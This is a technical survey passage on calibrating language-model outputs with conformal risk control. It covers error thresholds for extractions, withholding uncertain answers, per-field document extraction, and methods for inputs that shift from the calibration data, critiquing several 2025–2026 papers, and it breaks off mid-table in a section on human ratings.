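*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2025) includes the missing margin in a similar task, flagging wrong words in image captions. The paper uses the rule of risk-controlling prediction sets. If the developer fixes a finite list of thresholds beforehand, that rule amounts to fixed-sequence testing from the strictest threshold down, so it works even though the FDR isn't monotone.

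The margin would be fairly small. Judging by the figures for GPT-4.1, roughly 600 calibration extractions passed the cut-off. If their errors were independent, a binomial test with δ = 0.1 would allow 50 errors among 600, or 8.3%, compared with 60 under the plain rule.

A valid rule that uses a single cut-off for all text can still accept a high proportion of errors in some sections. Across all the drug labels, only 2.3% of extractions were wrong, so at α = 0.05 the rule accepted everything. With a separate cut-off for each section, it rejected 60% of the extractions about drug interactions and all of those about use in children, about a quarter of which were wrong.

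### Why one threshold cannot limit both errors

Before filtering, GPT-4.1 found 86% of the terms that physicians had marked in the radiology reports. The filter kept only 44.5% of the model's correct extractions, so the final list contained about 38% of the marked terms and the FNR rose from 14% to about 62%. Wrong items fell from about 20% of the list to 12%. After filtering, Llama-4-Maverick's list contained about 67% of the marked terms.

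In a hypothetical example of this conflict, a document mentions four drugs, and a model ranks eight candidates, placing the four drugs at positions 1, 2, 4 and 7. The threshold determines how many of the top candidates the system returns.

| Candidates returned | Newest candidate | FNR | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 2 | right | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
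| 5 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | right | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The system has to return at least seven candidates to bring the FNR to 0.1 or below, and three of the seven are wrong. It can return at most two to keep the FDR at 0.1 or below, and it then misses half the drugs. No threshold achieves both, because wrong candidates rank above the last two real drugs. Calibration selects a row of this table, and only a better ranking can change the rows. Both errors can be zero only if every real drug ranks above every wrong candidate.

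A developer who needs both limits can use two thresholds and a human reviewer. The system automatically accepts candidates that pass the strict threshold, which is calibrated for the FDR, and discards those that fail the lenient one, which is calibrated for the FNR. In the example, the system would accept the first two candidates and discard the eighth, and the reviewer would check the five in between.

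## Experiments that withhold uncertain answers

Many users want one answer, not a set. The system can then give the model's output if its confidence score is at least a cut-off τ, and withhold it otherwise. The methods here make this decision for each question, whereas SAFER declines a risk level for all questions at once. They aim to keep the average loss among the outputs they give at or below α. The loss can be a yes-or-no error or one minus an F1 score.

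### Why the loss can rise with the cut-off

Raising τ withholds more outputs, but it doesn't always lower the average loss among the rest. If a newly withheld output had a below-average loss, the average rises. Suppose a system lists the people named in each of six documents. In the invented numbers below, τ falls with each row, and the user sees one more list.

| Cut-off τ | F1 loss of the newest list | Lists given | Average loss among them |
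|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 6 | 0.15 |

With a limit of 0.1 and no allowance for sampling error, 0.95 passes, the next two cut-offs fail and 0.70 passes. Conformal risk control doesn't cover a loss like this, but fixed-sequence testing does. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies it from the highest cut-off down. In the example, the first failure would end the search at 0.90, before it reached 0.70. Chance failures at high cut-offs can therefore cause many good outputs to be withheld. To avoid judging a cut-off by one or two outputs, Kotte tests only cut-offs that at least 20 calibration outputs meet. This rule depends only on the scores, so the order of the tests is still fixed before anyone looks at the losses.

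Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, instead apply the Bonferroni correction to K cut-offs and use the lowest that passes, so an early failure doesn't end the search. The correction widens the margin. With 500 outputs above the cut-off and δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding margin is 0.087 for K = 200, compared with 0.048 for a single test at the full δ. Their printed algorithm uses δ where the theorem needs δ/K, so anyone who copies it loses the guarantee.

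### The least a system must withhold

If a model's average loss is above α, the system has to withhold some outputs, and a short calculation shows how many at least. Let μ be the average loss when the system gives every output, and let p be the share it gives. The outputs given contribute at most αp to μ, because their average loss is at most α. The withheld outputs contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. So

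μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

and rearranging gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

In Kotte's main example, a 72-billion-parameter model marks names in news articles with μ = 0.24. At α = 0.10, the system must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its outputs. A 3-billion-parameter model has μ = 0.42 on the same articles, so the system must withhold at least 35.6%. No choice of confidence score or statistical bound, and no amount of calibration data, can lower these minimums.

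A real system usually has to withhold more than the floor, which it reaches only if enough outputs have a loss of exactly 1 and the score separates them from the rest. Suppose the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and α = 0.25. The floor is one third, but even with a perfect ranking the system has to withhold half the outputs, since the better half has an average loss of 0.25. If the score carries no information, the outputs above any cut-off have the same average loss as the rest, so the system must withhold everything.

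The floor is easy to check because it requires only an estimate of μ. With 1,000 labelled examples and α = 0.10, sampling error could make the estimated floor too high by up to about 4.3 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

### How often a cut-off passed

Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, with up to six confidence scores and four risk levels from 0.05 to 0.20, for a total of 716 configurations. For names in text, the loss is one minus entity-level F1, which counts a name only if its boundaries and type are exactly right. For structured records, it is one minus field-level F1. Short answers must match a reference exactly. None of the losses is token-level F1.

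Kotte compared the Hoeffding bound with two alternatives. The first, the empirical Bernstein bound, has a smaller margin when losses vary little. The second tests a cut-off through a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + κ(α − loss) after each output, where κ is a bet of at most 0.5 set from the earlier losses. The cut-off passes if the stake reaches 1/δ. If the true average loss is α or more, the stake isn't expected to grow, so it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

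The three bounds differ most when data are scarce. At α = δ = 0.1, Hoeffding needs 150 calibration outputs above the cut-off even if every one is perfect, while Bernstein needs 71 and betting needs 49.

In the table, μ is an average over five of the models, and the last three columns show the number of configurations for which at least one cut-off passed.

| Task | μ | Floor at α = 0.10 | Configurations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
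|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in text | 0.46 | 40.0% | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Short answers | 0.62 | 57.8% | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple choice | 0.42 | 35.6% | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Structured records | 0.03 | 0% | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| All | | | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

Nearly all the successes were on structured records, where the average loss was already about 0.03 and most systems could give every output. Kotte notes that these records follow templates, which may make them unusually easy. On the other three tasks, the best method succeeded in 8 of 628 configurations, and in none at α = 0.10 or below. With a limit of 0.40, 28% of configurations could be certified for names, 13% for short answers and 19% for multiple choice.

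The floor explains only part of the failures that Kotte attributes to it, because a system that must withhold at least 40% of its outputs could still give up to 60%. The confidence scores seem to be the larger problem. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the gap between the top two tokens' probabilities scored about 0.52 to 0.54 for names. The share of ten samples that agree with the main output did better, at 0.65 to 0.72, and reached 0.82 on trivia questions.

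The structured collection also had too few calibration examples for the Hoeffding bound at α = 0.05. It had 360, and the bound would have needed 600 even if all of them were perfect, so the count for Hoeffding at that level had to be zero.

Over five random splits of test data from the same source, each method's passing cut-offs exceeded the target in only one of 261 to 409 certified cases, although δ = 0.1 would allow far more. This suggests that the bounds are stricter than necessary. A tighter p-value, standard in Learn then Test, certified 94 configurations instead of 51 to 80 and exceeded the target in 6 of 479 cases.

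The models date from 2024 and 2025. A current model would have a lower average loss on most of these tasks and therefore a lower floor.

### Moving the cut-off to other data

Kotte also chose cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another, such as moving from news articles to social media posts or from trivia to search-engine questions. At α = 0.10, the loss among the outputs given exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs. The two runs that met the target gave almost no outputs. Average losses on the new data were 0.40 to 0.84, so the minimum share of outputs that had to be withheld to meet the target ranged from 33% to about 82%.

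An adaptive rule, which adjusts τ after every output, also missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. Kotte concludes that adaptation can't overcome the floor. That is true as mathematics, but this experiment is poor evidence about adaptation, because the printed rule moves τ the wrong way. It is

new τ = old τ + γ(α − loss),

where γ is the step size and a withheld output counts as a loss of 0. After a bad output, the loss is above α and τ falls, so the system releases more. The pseudocode and the proof in the appendix have the same sign.

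The results are consistent with the reversed sign. In one run with an average loss of 0.53, the system withheld only 1% of its outputs, when a working rule would have withheld most of them. In two other runs it withheld everything. The printed rule can produce both extremes, because frequent errors push τ to its lowest value, while a τ above every score keeps rising because withheld outputs count as perfect. The same doubt applies to the rule's good results on data in time order, where it missed the target in 1 of 25 configurations, compared with 15 for a fixed cut-off.

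Reversing the sign would still not achieve the stated goal, because the corrected rule would steer the average loss over all inputs, with withheld outputs counted as 0, rather than the average loss among the outputs given.

A third method had no violations in the 16 runs, but only because it withheld almost every output. It tracks the running loss at each cut-off and releases an output only if the bound for that cut-off is at most α. On easier data it was useful, releasing 65% of structured records at α = 0.10 and 97% of the name lists from one model at α = 0.40. It also requires the true loss of every output, including the withheld ones, so someone would have to label them all.

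### Accepting a form field by field

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tests a system that accepts or withholds each field separately, so that one doubtful field doesn't hold back the rest of the document. Withheld fields go to a person. The main data are 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the text of 800 receipts, and 49.0% of these fields were correct according to automatic labels. If at most 10% of the accepted fields may be wrong (α = 0.10), the system can accept at most 54.4% of the fields and must withhold at least 45.6%.

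The usual procedure picks the lowest cut-off at which

(1 + errors among accepted fields)/(1 + accepted fields) ≤ α

on the calibration data. Gurram identifies three ways in which this fails on documents.

Fields from the same receipt tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than independent fields would. Gurram estimates that this clustering roughly halves the effective number of calibration fields. With the usual procedure, 10.5% of accepted fields were wrong on average, and the error rate exceeded the 10% target in half the random splits. The average is only slightly above the target, and a guarantee that holds on average would allow that many splits to exceed it. Clustering is more harmful when a method divides the fields into many groups with their own cut-offs, where the error rate was 12.2% and 78% of splits exceeded the target.

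The second failure comes from training the confidence score on the same fields used to set the cut-off. With this overlap, a flexible score built from decision trees accepted 41.6% of fields with 12.7% errors, and its error rate exceeded the target in 95% of splits. When Gurram trained the score and set the cut-off on separate documents, the same kind of score accepted 26.6% with 9.2% errors. The overlap barely affected a simple five-signal score, so the mistake is easy to miss until someone switches to a more flexible one.

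Ties between scores are the third problem. In one run, a processing step had failed and one of the five signals was zero for every field. The calibration data had only 257 distinct scores, compared with 1,702 in an intact run. A cut-off must accept tied fields together. The smallest group it could accept had 245 fields with 11.4% errors, and no cut-off could pass. Gurram confirmed the cause by setting the same signal to zero in the intact data, which reduced the share of fields accepted under a high-probability guarantee from 3.0% to 0.1%.

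After fixing these problems, Gurram measured how many fields each kind of guarantee allows at α = 0.10.

| Guarantee | Fields accepted | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| High probability, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| High probability, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| High probability, if only documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% |

Only the last row's assumption suits receipts, and at 6% that row saves a reviewer very little work. Part of the drop after the first row comes from a simpler confidence score, so the rows don't isolate the effect of the guarantee. The last row's guarantee also bounds a different quantity, the average of the per-document error rates.

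The accuracy of the labels may matter more than the statistical method. When three people checked fields accepted under the first guarantee, they found 1.3% wrong. The automatic labels had marked many correct fields as errors, so the system was sending reviewers far more fields than a 10% error rate requires. None of the guarantees in the table limits missing fields, because a field that the model never extracted has no score to test.

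### Weaker guarantees that release more answers

High-probability bounds make a system withhold answers it could safely have given. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) instead uses a guarantee that holds only in the limit of infinitely many calibration examples. An answer counts as correct if its token-level F1 with at least one reference is 0.5 or higher, so "Roosevelt" is correct when the reference is "Franklin Delano Roosevelt".

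Lin and Dong's method replaces the error rate with a sum. At α = 0.15, each wrong answer given adds 0.85, each right one subtracts 0.15, and a withheld answer adds nothing. The sum is at most 0 exactly when at most 15% of the answers given are wrong. It can still rise or fall as the cut-off τ changes, so they require the sum plus a correction of about 0.85 to be at most 0 at the chosen cut-off and at every stricter one.

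On CoQA, the method returned 42.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. The error rate exceeded the 15% limit in 14% of splits. A rule based on the Clopper–Pearson bound returned 35.4% of the answers, of which 12.6% were wrong, and exceeded the limit in 3% of splits. The repair with an exact guarantee, which makes each example's loss monotone, returned only 12.8% of answers on average over two models.

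These figures deserve little weight, partly because the rule as printed would withhold nearly everything. The strictest cut-off gives only the most confident answer. If that answer is correct, the sum is −0.15 and the correction raises it to about 0.70, which fails. Only six or more correct answers tied for the top score could pass.

The results on medical exam questions also contradict each other. With Llama-3.1-8B, a cut-off answered 50.0% of questions, and 19.1% of those answers were wrong. The new method answered 55.3%, and 13.9% of those were wrong. Both used the same ranking, so answering more questions cannot reduce the number of wrong answers. Yet by these figures, the cut-off gave wrong answers to 9.6% of all questions and the new method to 7.7%.

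*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang et al., 2025) avoids the monotonicity problem by counting every withheld answer as a loss of 0. Raising τ can then only lower the loss, so conformal risk control applies directly. But the guarantee no longer bounds the average loss on the answers that users see. With μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, a system could show a random 41% of its answers and withhold the rest. The loss averaged over all questions would be just below 0.10, but the average loss on the answers shown would still be 0.24.

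They calibrate in batches to make the cut-off τ more stable. One version, the bootstrap, resamples the answers within each batch, and the other gives them random weights. Random weights gave the most stable cut-offs in their tests. With batching, the correction for finite data is 1/(G + 1), where G is the number of batches, not answers. For 1,000 answers in 20 batches, the correction is 0.048 instead of 0.001, which uses up almost all of a 5% risk level.

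The loss in these tests is based on BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning. In the main result, at α = 0.20, the average loss was 86.0% lower for the answers given than for those withheld when the score measured agreement with the other answers, and 46.5% lower when a language model graded each answer. With fixed cut-offs on those grades, it was about 9% lower. However, Pang and colleagues had deliberately added noise, such as gibberish, off-topic text and strings of emoji, which made up 25 to 40% of each answer pool. Measuring agreement between answers filters out gibberish easily, but it would be much less effective against a plausible mistake that the model repeats.

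### A withheld answer or a large set

None of these studies tests both prediction sets and withheld answers on the same users, but a hypothetical example shows what each method offers at the same α. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, a later sample is right on another 20, and no sample is right on the remaining 10. The loss is exact match, α = 0.1, and the corrections for finite data are small enough to ignore.

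| | Withholding, with a perfect confidence score | Prediction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a right answer shown | 70 | 90 |
| Questions with only wrong answers shown | 7 | 10 |
| Questions with nothing shown | 23 | 0 |

The sets show the right answer to 20 more questions, but the user has to recognise it. A user who always takes the first answer gets 70 right and 30 wrong, the same as without calibration. With withholding, that user sees 77 answers, 7 of them wrong. A real confidence score would withhold more than 23 answers, and some of those would have been right.

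At α = 0.05, prediction sets cannot meet the error target, because 10% of the questions have no correct sample. Withholding answers can still meet it if the score is good enough, since the system can drop 27 questions and answer 73, getting three wrong.

The prediction sets for Natural Questions averaged about 25 answers at α = 0.3 under token-level F1. On the open version of that dataset, Kotte's largest model had an average exact-match loss of 0.70, so a single-answer system would have to withhold at least 57% of questions at the same α. Both figures are high, but they are only roughly comparable because the models and losses differ and exact match is stricter than token-level F1.

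A developer could have the system give one answer when confidence is high and a set otherwise. The developer would then need to calibrate the sets separately, on questions where the system withholds its single answer. In the example, sets calibrated on all questions contain a right answer for 90% of questions overall, but for only about two-thirds of the 23 questions with withheld answers, where the first answer is always wrong.

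## When new inputs differ from the calibration data

A system that meets its target on average can still do much worse on one kind of input than on another, even if nothing has changed since calibration. If new inputs come from a different source, the average itself can miss the target. If the risk differs between kinds of input, a change in their mix also changes the average.

### Easy and hard questions

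Suppose 85% of questions are easy and 15% are hard. At the chosen λ, the risk is 0.02 on easy questions and 0.50 on hard ones. The overall risk is

0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.092,

which meets a target of α = 0.1. Someone who asks only hard questions faces five times that target. If the share of hard questions doubles to 30%, the overall risk rises to 0.164, although the model is as good as before on both kinds.

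If the system can tell the two kinds of question apart before it answers, the developer can calibrate a separate λ for each, as Singer and colleagues did for languages. Each kind then needs its own labeled questions. A calibration set of 500 questions would contain about 75 hard ones, which is enough for α = 0.1 but not for α = 0.01.

Splitting the questions further can't produce a guarantee for each individual question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *SConU* that such a guarantee is infeasible in most text generation. A given question will almost never appear in the calibration set, and without further assumptions its loss may be very different from the loss on similar questions.

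A rough check is to measure the miss rate separately for each set size. Wang and colleagues did this for Qwen-2.5-14B on medical exam questions. They set α to 0.34 because about a third of the questions had no correct answer among ten samples. The smallest sets, which look the most certain, had the highest miss rate: 34.3% for sets with one answer, compared with 28.0% for two and 10.6% for three.

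### How quickly the bound becomes empty

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Write Zᵢ for calibration example i with its correct answer, and Zₙ₊₁ for the new example. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the standard rule satisfies

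E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + B · Σ TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁),

where the sum runs over all n calibration examples. With n = 2,500, α = 0.3 and B = 1, a distance of 0.00028 per example adds 0.7, and the bound reaches 1. No loss exceeds 1 anyway, so the bound is then empty. A distance that small could mean that about three new questions in 10,000 are of a kind absent from the calibration source. Those questions can raise the average loss by at most 0.00028, so the bound is far too pessimistic here.

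The sum appears because the proof replaces every calibration example with one from the new source and adds a penalty each time. When the calibration examples are independent draws from one source and the new example is independent of them, replacing only the new example is enough. Since λ̂ doesn't depend on the new example, and the expected losses under the two sources differ by at most B · TV at any fixed λ, the risk is at most α + B · TV.

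The table compares these bounds at α = 0.3 with a third one by Farinhas and colleagues, explained below.

| Distance | Sum over 2,500 examples | Farinhas and colleagues, equal weights | Replacing only the new example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.55 | 0.3002 | 0.3001 |
| 0.00028 | empty | 0.3006 | 0.3003 |
| 0.01 | empty | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | empty | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | empty | about 1 | 0.65 |

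Even the best of these bounds is of little use for text, because distances between collections of text are large. If a classifier can tell with 85% accuracy whether a question came from the old or the new source, given equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 0.70 and none of the three bounds guarantees anything. A classifier can separate medical questions from legal ones more accurately than that.

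A system can still meet its target loss when the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. For example, medical and legal questions can look completely different but be equally hard for the model. In practice, though, changing the source of the inputs often raises the loss. In Kotte's transfer tests, the loss exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs.

### Reweighting for a known shift

A much stronger result is available when only the mix of inputs changes, and the distribution of correct answers for any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Let w(x) be the probability of input x in the new data divided by its probability in the calibration data. For a new input x, the rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues chooses the smallest λ for which

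(Σ w(Xᵢ) Lᵢ(λ) + w(x) B) / (Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α.

This weighting keeps the expected loss on the new data at or below α, with no extra term. The proof differs from the standard one in a single step. Given the unordered set of n + 1 examples, the probability that a particular example is the new one is proportional to its weight, instead of being equal for all of them.

In the example above, suppose the calibration set has 850 easy and 150 hard questions, and 30% of the new questions are hard. A hard question gets a weight of 0.30/0.15 = 2 and an easy one 0.70/0.85 = 0.82. At the old λ, the losses sum to 17 on the easy questions and 75 on the hard ones. The standard rule computes (92 + 1)/1,001 = 0.093 and accepts this λ. For a hard new question, the weighted rule computes (14 + 150 + 2)/1,002 = 0.166, rejects this λ, and increases it until the average risk for the new mix is low enough. Because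 reweighting corrects only the average, the risk could still be 0.01 on easy questions and 0.30 on hard ones, which is three times the permitted risk.

Covariate shift also excludes cases where the correct answer to a question changes. For example, the answer to "Who leads this country?" can change, and no weighting of questions can correct for that.

The weights are usually unknown, but a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can estimate them. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A large weight can force the system to return its largest set. With a total calibration weight of 1,000 and α = 0.1, this happens for any new input with a weight above 111, because the fictitious loss B alone then exceeds the limit.

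### Weights chosen in advance

Farinhas and colleagues don't require the developer to know how the data have changed. Their method, non-exchangeable conformal risk control, gives each calibration example a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, higher for examples that probably resemble the new one. It chooses the smallest λ for which

(Σ wᵢ Lᵢ(λ) + B) / (Σ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α.

The guarantee has an extra term:

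E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + (B − A) · Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(Z, Zⁱ).

Here A is the smallest possible loss, w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by (Σ wᵢ + 1), Z is the whole sequence of examples, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped. If the data are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution, so the extra term is zero whatever the weights. Otherwise, an example that differs greatly from the new one adds little to this term if its weight is small.

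Setting all the weights to zero would remove the extra term, but then only the fictitious loss B would remain and no λ would pass. At α = 0.1, the weights must sum to at least 9. Farinhas and colleagues therefore minimise the extra term minus a reward for spreading the weight evenly. If examples become steadily less relevant with age, the weights that solve this problem shrink by a constant factor per time step. The true distances are rarely known, so the developer usually has to guess the factor.

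The experiments used artificial series of 2,000 time steps, where each input could have up to ten labels. In one version, the relation between inputs and labels changed abruptly at steps 500 and 1,500, and in another it drifted gradually. Each example's weight was 0.99 raised to the power of its age in steps, so an example 100 steps old had a weight of 0.37 and one 500 steps old had a weight of 0.007. The target false negative rate was 0.2.

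| Data | FNR, equal weights | FNR, weights by age |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Abrupt changes | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Gradual drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |

The weighted rule met the target on average and recovered faster after each abrupt change, though not immediately. Farinhas and colleagues don't plot the set sizes, only the thresholds, but both rules used the same model, so the lower false negative rate had to come from including more labels.

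Discounting old examples also has a drawback when the data distribution stays the same. Only every second time step supplied a calibration example, so the weights summed to at most about 50, however long the series was. The fictitious example alone therefore uses up about 0.02 of the permitted 0.2, which probably explains part of the low FNR on exchangeable data.

### Weights that depend on the question

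In the Natural Questions experiment, Farinhas and colleagues gave more weight to calibration questions similar to the new question, which cut the average set from 24.6 answers to 23.0 at the same risk. They measured similarity with a model that turns sentences into vectors. The questions came from random splits of one collection, so there was no shift to correct. The sets shrank because the weights adapted the threshold to each question.

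The main theorem doesn't cover these weights, because it requires weights fixed without looking at the data. Suppose the pile contains two questions about football and one about chemistry, and a calibration question gets a weight of 1 if it is similar to the new question and 0 if it isn't. Both calibration weights are 0 if the chemistry question is the new one, but one of them is 1 if a football question is. Given the weights, the three questions are therefore no longer equally likely to be the new one.

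The theorem still holds if each distance is computed given the weights and the extra term is averaged over them. But that term can be nonzero even for exchangeable data, and computing it requires knowing the distributions. The measured risk of 0.30 suggests the term did little harm here.

### Estimating the shift from unlabelled questions

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate the weights from a batch of new questions without answers. They convert each question into a vector of 384 numbers and train a classifier to distinguish calibration questions from new ones. Because the new question's own weight can be very large, they replace it with the largest weight of any calibration question. They can then use one threshold for the whole batch.

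This replacement makes the sets smaller but loses the exact guarantee under covariate shift. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus a weighted sum of distances, which is similar to the extra term above but compares scores instead of questions. Questions on two subjects can therefore be entirely different without weakening the guarantee, as long as their scores have similar distributions. The method can still return everything, which happens at α = 0.1 when one calibration question carries more than a ninth of the total calibration weight.

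Lin and colleagues calibrated on one subject of MMLU and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. They used 16 open models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, and aimed for 90% coverage. With the standard method, coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several models. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model and made the sets modestly larger. The paper shows these results in charts and doesn't give averages.

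Coverage rose most on the pairs where the standard method did worst. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the new method responds to the shift instead of enlarging every set. But running the standard method at a lower α, which enlarges the sets, would probably also help those pairs most, since they have the most room to improve. Comparing coverage at equal average set size would be a fairer test.

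### Unknown mixtures

Sometimes the kinds of input stay the same but their proportions change by an unknown amount, as with the easy and hard questions. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate which kind each new input belongs to. If v_k is the estimated probability of kind k, n_k is its number of calibration examples, and m_k(λ) is how many of them have a score of at most λ, the method picks the smallest λ for which

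Σ v_k · m_k(λ) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

One version computes v_k for each input separately, and another averages it over a batch of new inputs. The batch version requires the classifier to be right only on average within each possible mixture.

The proof for the version with separate thresholds has a gap. It assumes that a new input's score is exchangeable with all the scores of its kind, even conditional on the classifier's output for that input. But inputs with ambiguous classifier outputs may be unusually hard for their kind, in which case their threshold can be too low. Averaging over a large batch mostly avoids this, because every input gets nearly the same threshold.

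A third version needs no labels for the kinds. It uses only the calibration examples most similar to the new input and gives the closest ones more weight. Wang and colleagues offer no guarantee for this version, but it is the one they tested on a language model. LLaMA-3-8B answered trivia questions and arithmetic word problems, and the system flagged an answer as a hallucination if its uncertainty score exceeded a cut-off. They calibrated the cut-off on wrong answers only, because they were aiming for a chosen recall, the share of wrong answers that the system flags.

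Across 100 random mixtures of the two kinds of question, average recall was close to the target with both a single cut-off and similarity weights. With a single cut-off, recall varied widely from one mixture to another, and the weights reduced that variation. The variation matters more than the average because a developer faces only one mixture. The output is a flag rather than a set, so higher recall leads to more false alarms on correct answers instead of larger sets.

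A developer who knows the kinds of input but can't estimate their mixture could calibrate for the hardest kind alone. In image tests by Wang and colleagues, this met the coverage target on every mixture but far exceeded it.

### Refusing unusual questions

SConU leaves the calibration rule unchanged and refuses questions that look unlike the calibration data. It measures the model's uncertainty about each question by entropy and computes

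p = (1 + number of calibration questions at least as uncertain) / (n + 1).

If 19 of 500 calibration questions are at least as uncertain as the new one, p is 20/501, or about 0.04. The system refuses to answer the question if p is at or below a cut-off, which Wang and colleagues set equal to α.

In the main test, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with α = 0.28. Prediction sets calibrated on psychology questions missed the right answer on 83% of maths questions, but on 15% of the maths questions that passed the screen.

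The system must have refused many questions to achieve that improvement. Screening doesn't change the sets, so the arithmetic for withheld answers applies. If both figures come from the same scores, the system refused at least (0.83 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or 80%, of the maths questions. Refusing them may well be the right response to such a large shift, but it leaves few maths questions answered.

Even when there is no shift, the screen refuses some questions, because up to a share α of ordinary questions, here 28%, fall below the cut-off by construction. A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts only those calibration questions whose own sets contain the right answer. Wang and colleagues state that the same limit applies to SConU-Pro, but that can't be true in general, because counting fewer questions can only lower p. In the worst case, SConU-Pro would refuse about 2α of ordinary questions, or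 56%.

Without SConU-Pro, after calibration on psychology or biology, the average set in other subjects contained fewer than one answer because many sets were empty. With SConU-Pro, every set for the questions that passed the screen contained exactly one answer, and in most subjects all of those answers were correct. The screen had evidently kept only questions that were easy for the model.

Passing the screen doesn't prove that a question is exchangeable with the calibration data. The theorem about p limits unnecessary refusals, not errors on the questions that pass. Because the test detects only unusually high uncertainty, questions on a new subject would pass if the model were confidently wrong about them.

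### Scores from inside the model

The shift would matter less if the score behaved similarly across subjects. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) look for such a score in the model's internal layers, the successive stages of computation that turn a question into an answer. At each layer, they estimate how probable the sampled answer is with and without the question. They sum the gain in average log-probability from including the question over the layers to measure how much the question supports the answer. They rescale this sum to between 0 and 1 among the samples for each question, then average it with the share of samples that give the same answer. They use the resulting score in ordinary split conformal prediction.

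This score was compared with SConU-Pro on MMLU-Pro, with calibration on one subject and testing on another. Averaged over five models, the miss rate was 11.9% with this score and 14.4% with SConU-Pro, and the average set had 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. SConU-Pro refuses some questions, so the two methods may not have answered the same ones. The comparison also has no figures for plain conformal prediction.

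The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B when calibration and test questions came from the same collection, with a permitted miss rate of 30%.

| Collection | SConU-Pro: miss rate | SConU-Pro: set size | Internal score: miss rate | Internal score: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21.5% | 2.30 | 19.2% | 1.98 |
| CoQA | 22.3% | 2.42 | 22.6% | 2.09 |

All four miss rates are well below 30%, so the 14% reduction in set size is the gain that matters here. Split conformal prediction should come much closer to the permitted rate unless many scores are tied. The printed formula does create ties, because whenever all the samples for a question are identical, the rescaled sum is 0 and the answer's score is exactly 0.5. The formula therefore gives a unanimous answer a lower score than the best-supported answer to a multiple-choice question on which the samples disagree. Correcting this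 might shrink the sets further.

Wang and colleagues don't claim that internal scores restore the guarantee when new inputs differ from the calibration data. The method also needs access to the model's layers, so it can't be used with commercial models that return only text.

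## Studies with people: whether token F1 tracks correctness and whether sets help users

A guarantee on token-level F1 matters to a user only if F1 tracks whether answers are right. Even then, a set that contains a right answer helps only if the user picks it. Researchers have tested both conditions in separate experiments with people.

### How well F1 agrees with people

Bulian, Buck and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages (*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, 2022). Raters decided whether a model's answer gave at least as much relevant information as the reference, without adding anything misleading. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues judged 1,490 answers that 12 systems gave to 301 questions from the open version of Natural Questions (*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era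 of Large Language Models*, 2023). Ho, Huang and colleagues rated 1,288 answers from eight open models (*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, 2025). Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people check 3,313 list items written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5 (*ListQA*, 2026).

The table shows how well each automatic measure agreed with people. Word overlap means token-level F1, except in the last row, where it means ROUGE-1, a similar count of shared words. In every row except Kamalloo's, an answer counts as right if its overlap is at least 0.5.

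| Study | Statistic | Exact match | Word overlap | Best model as judge |
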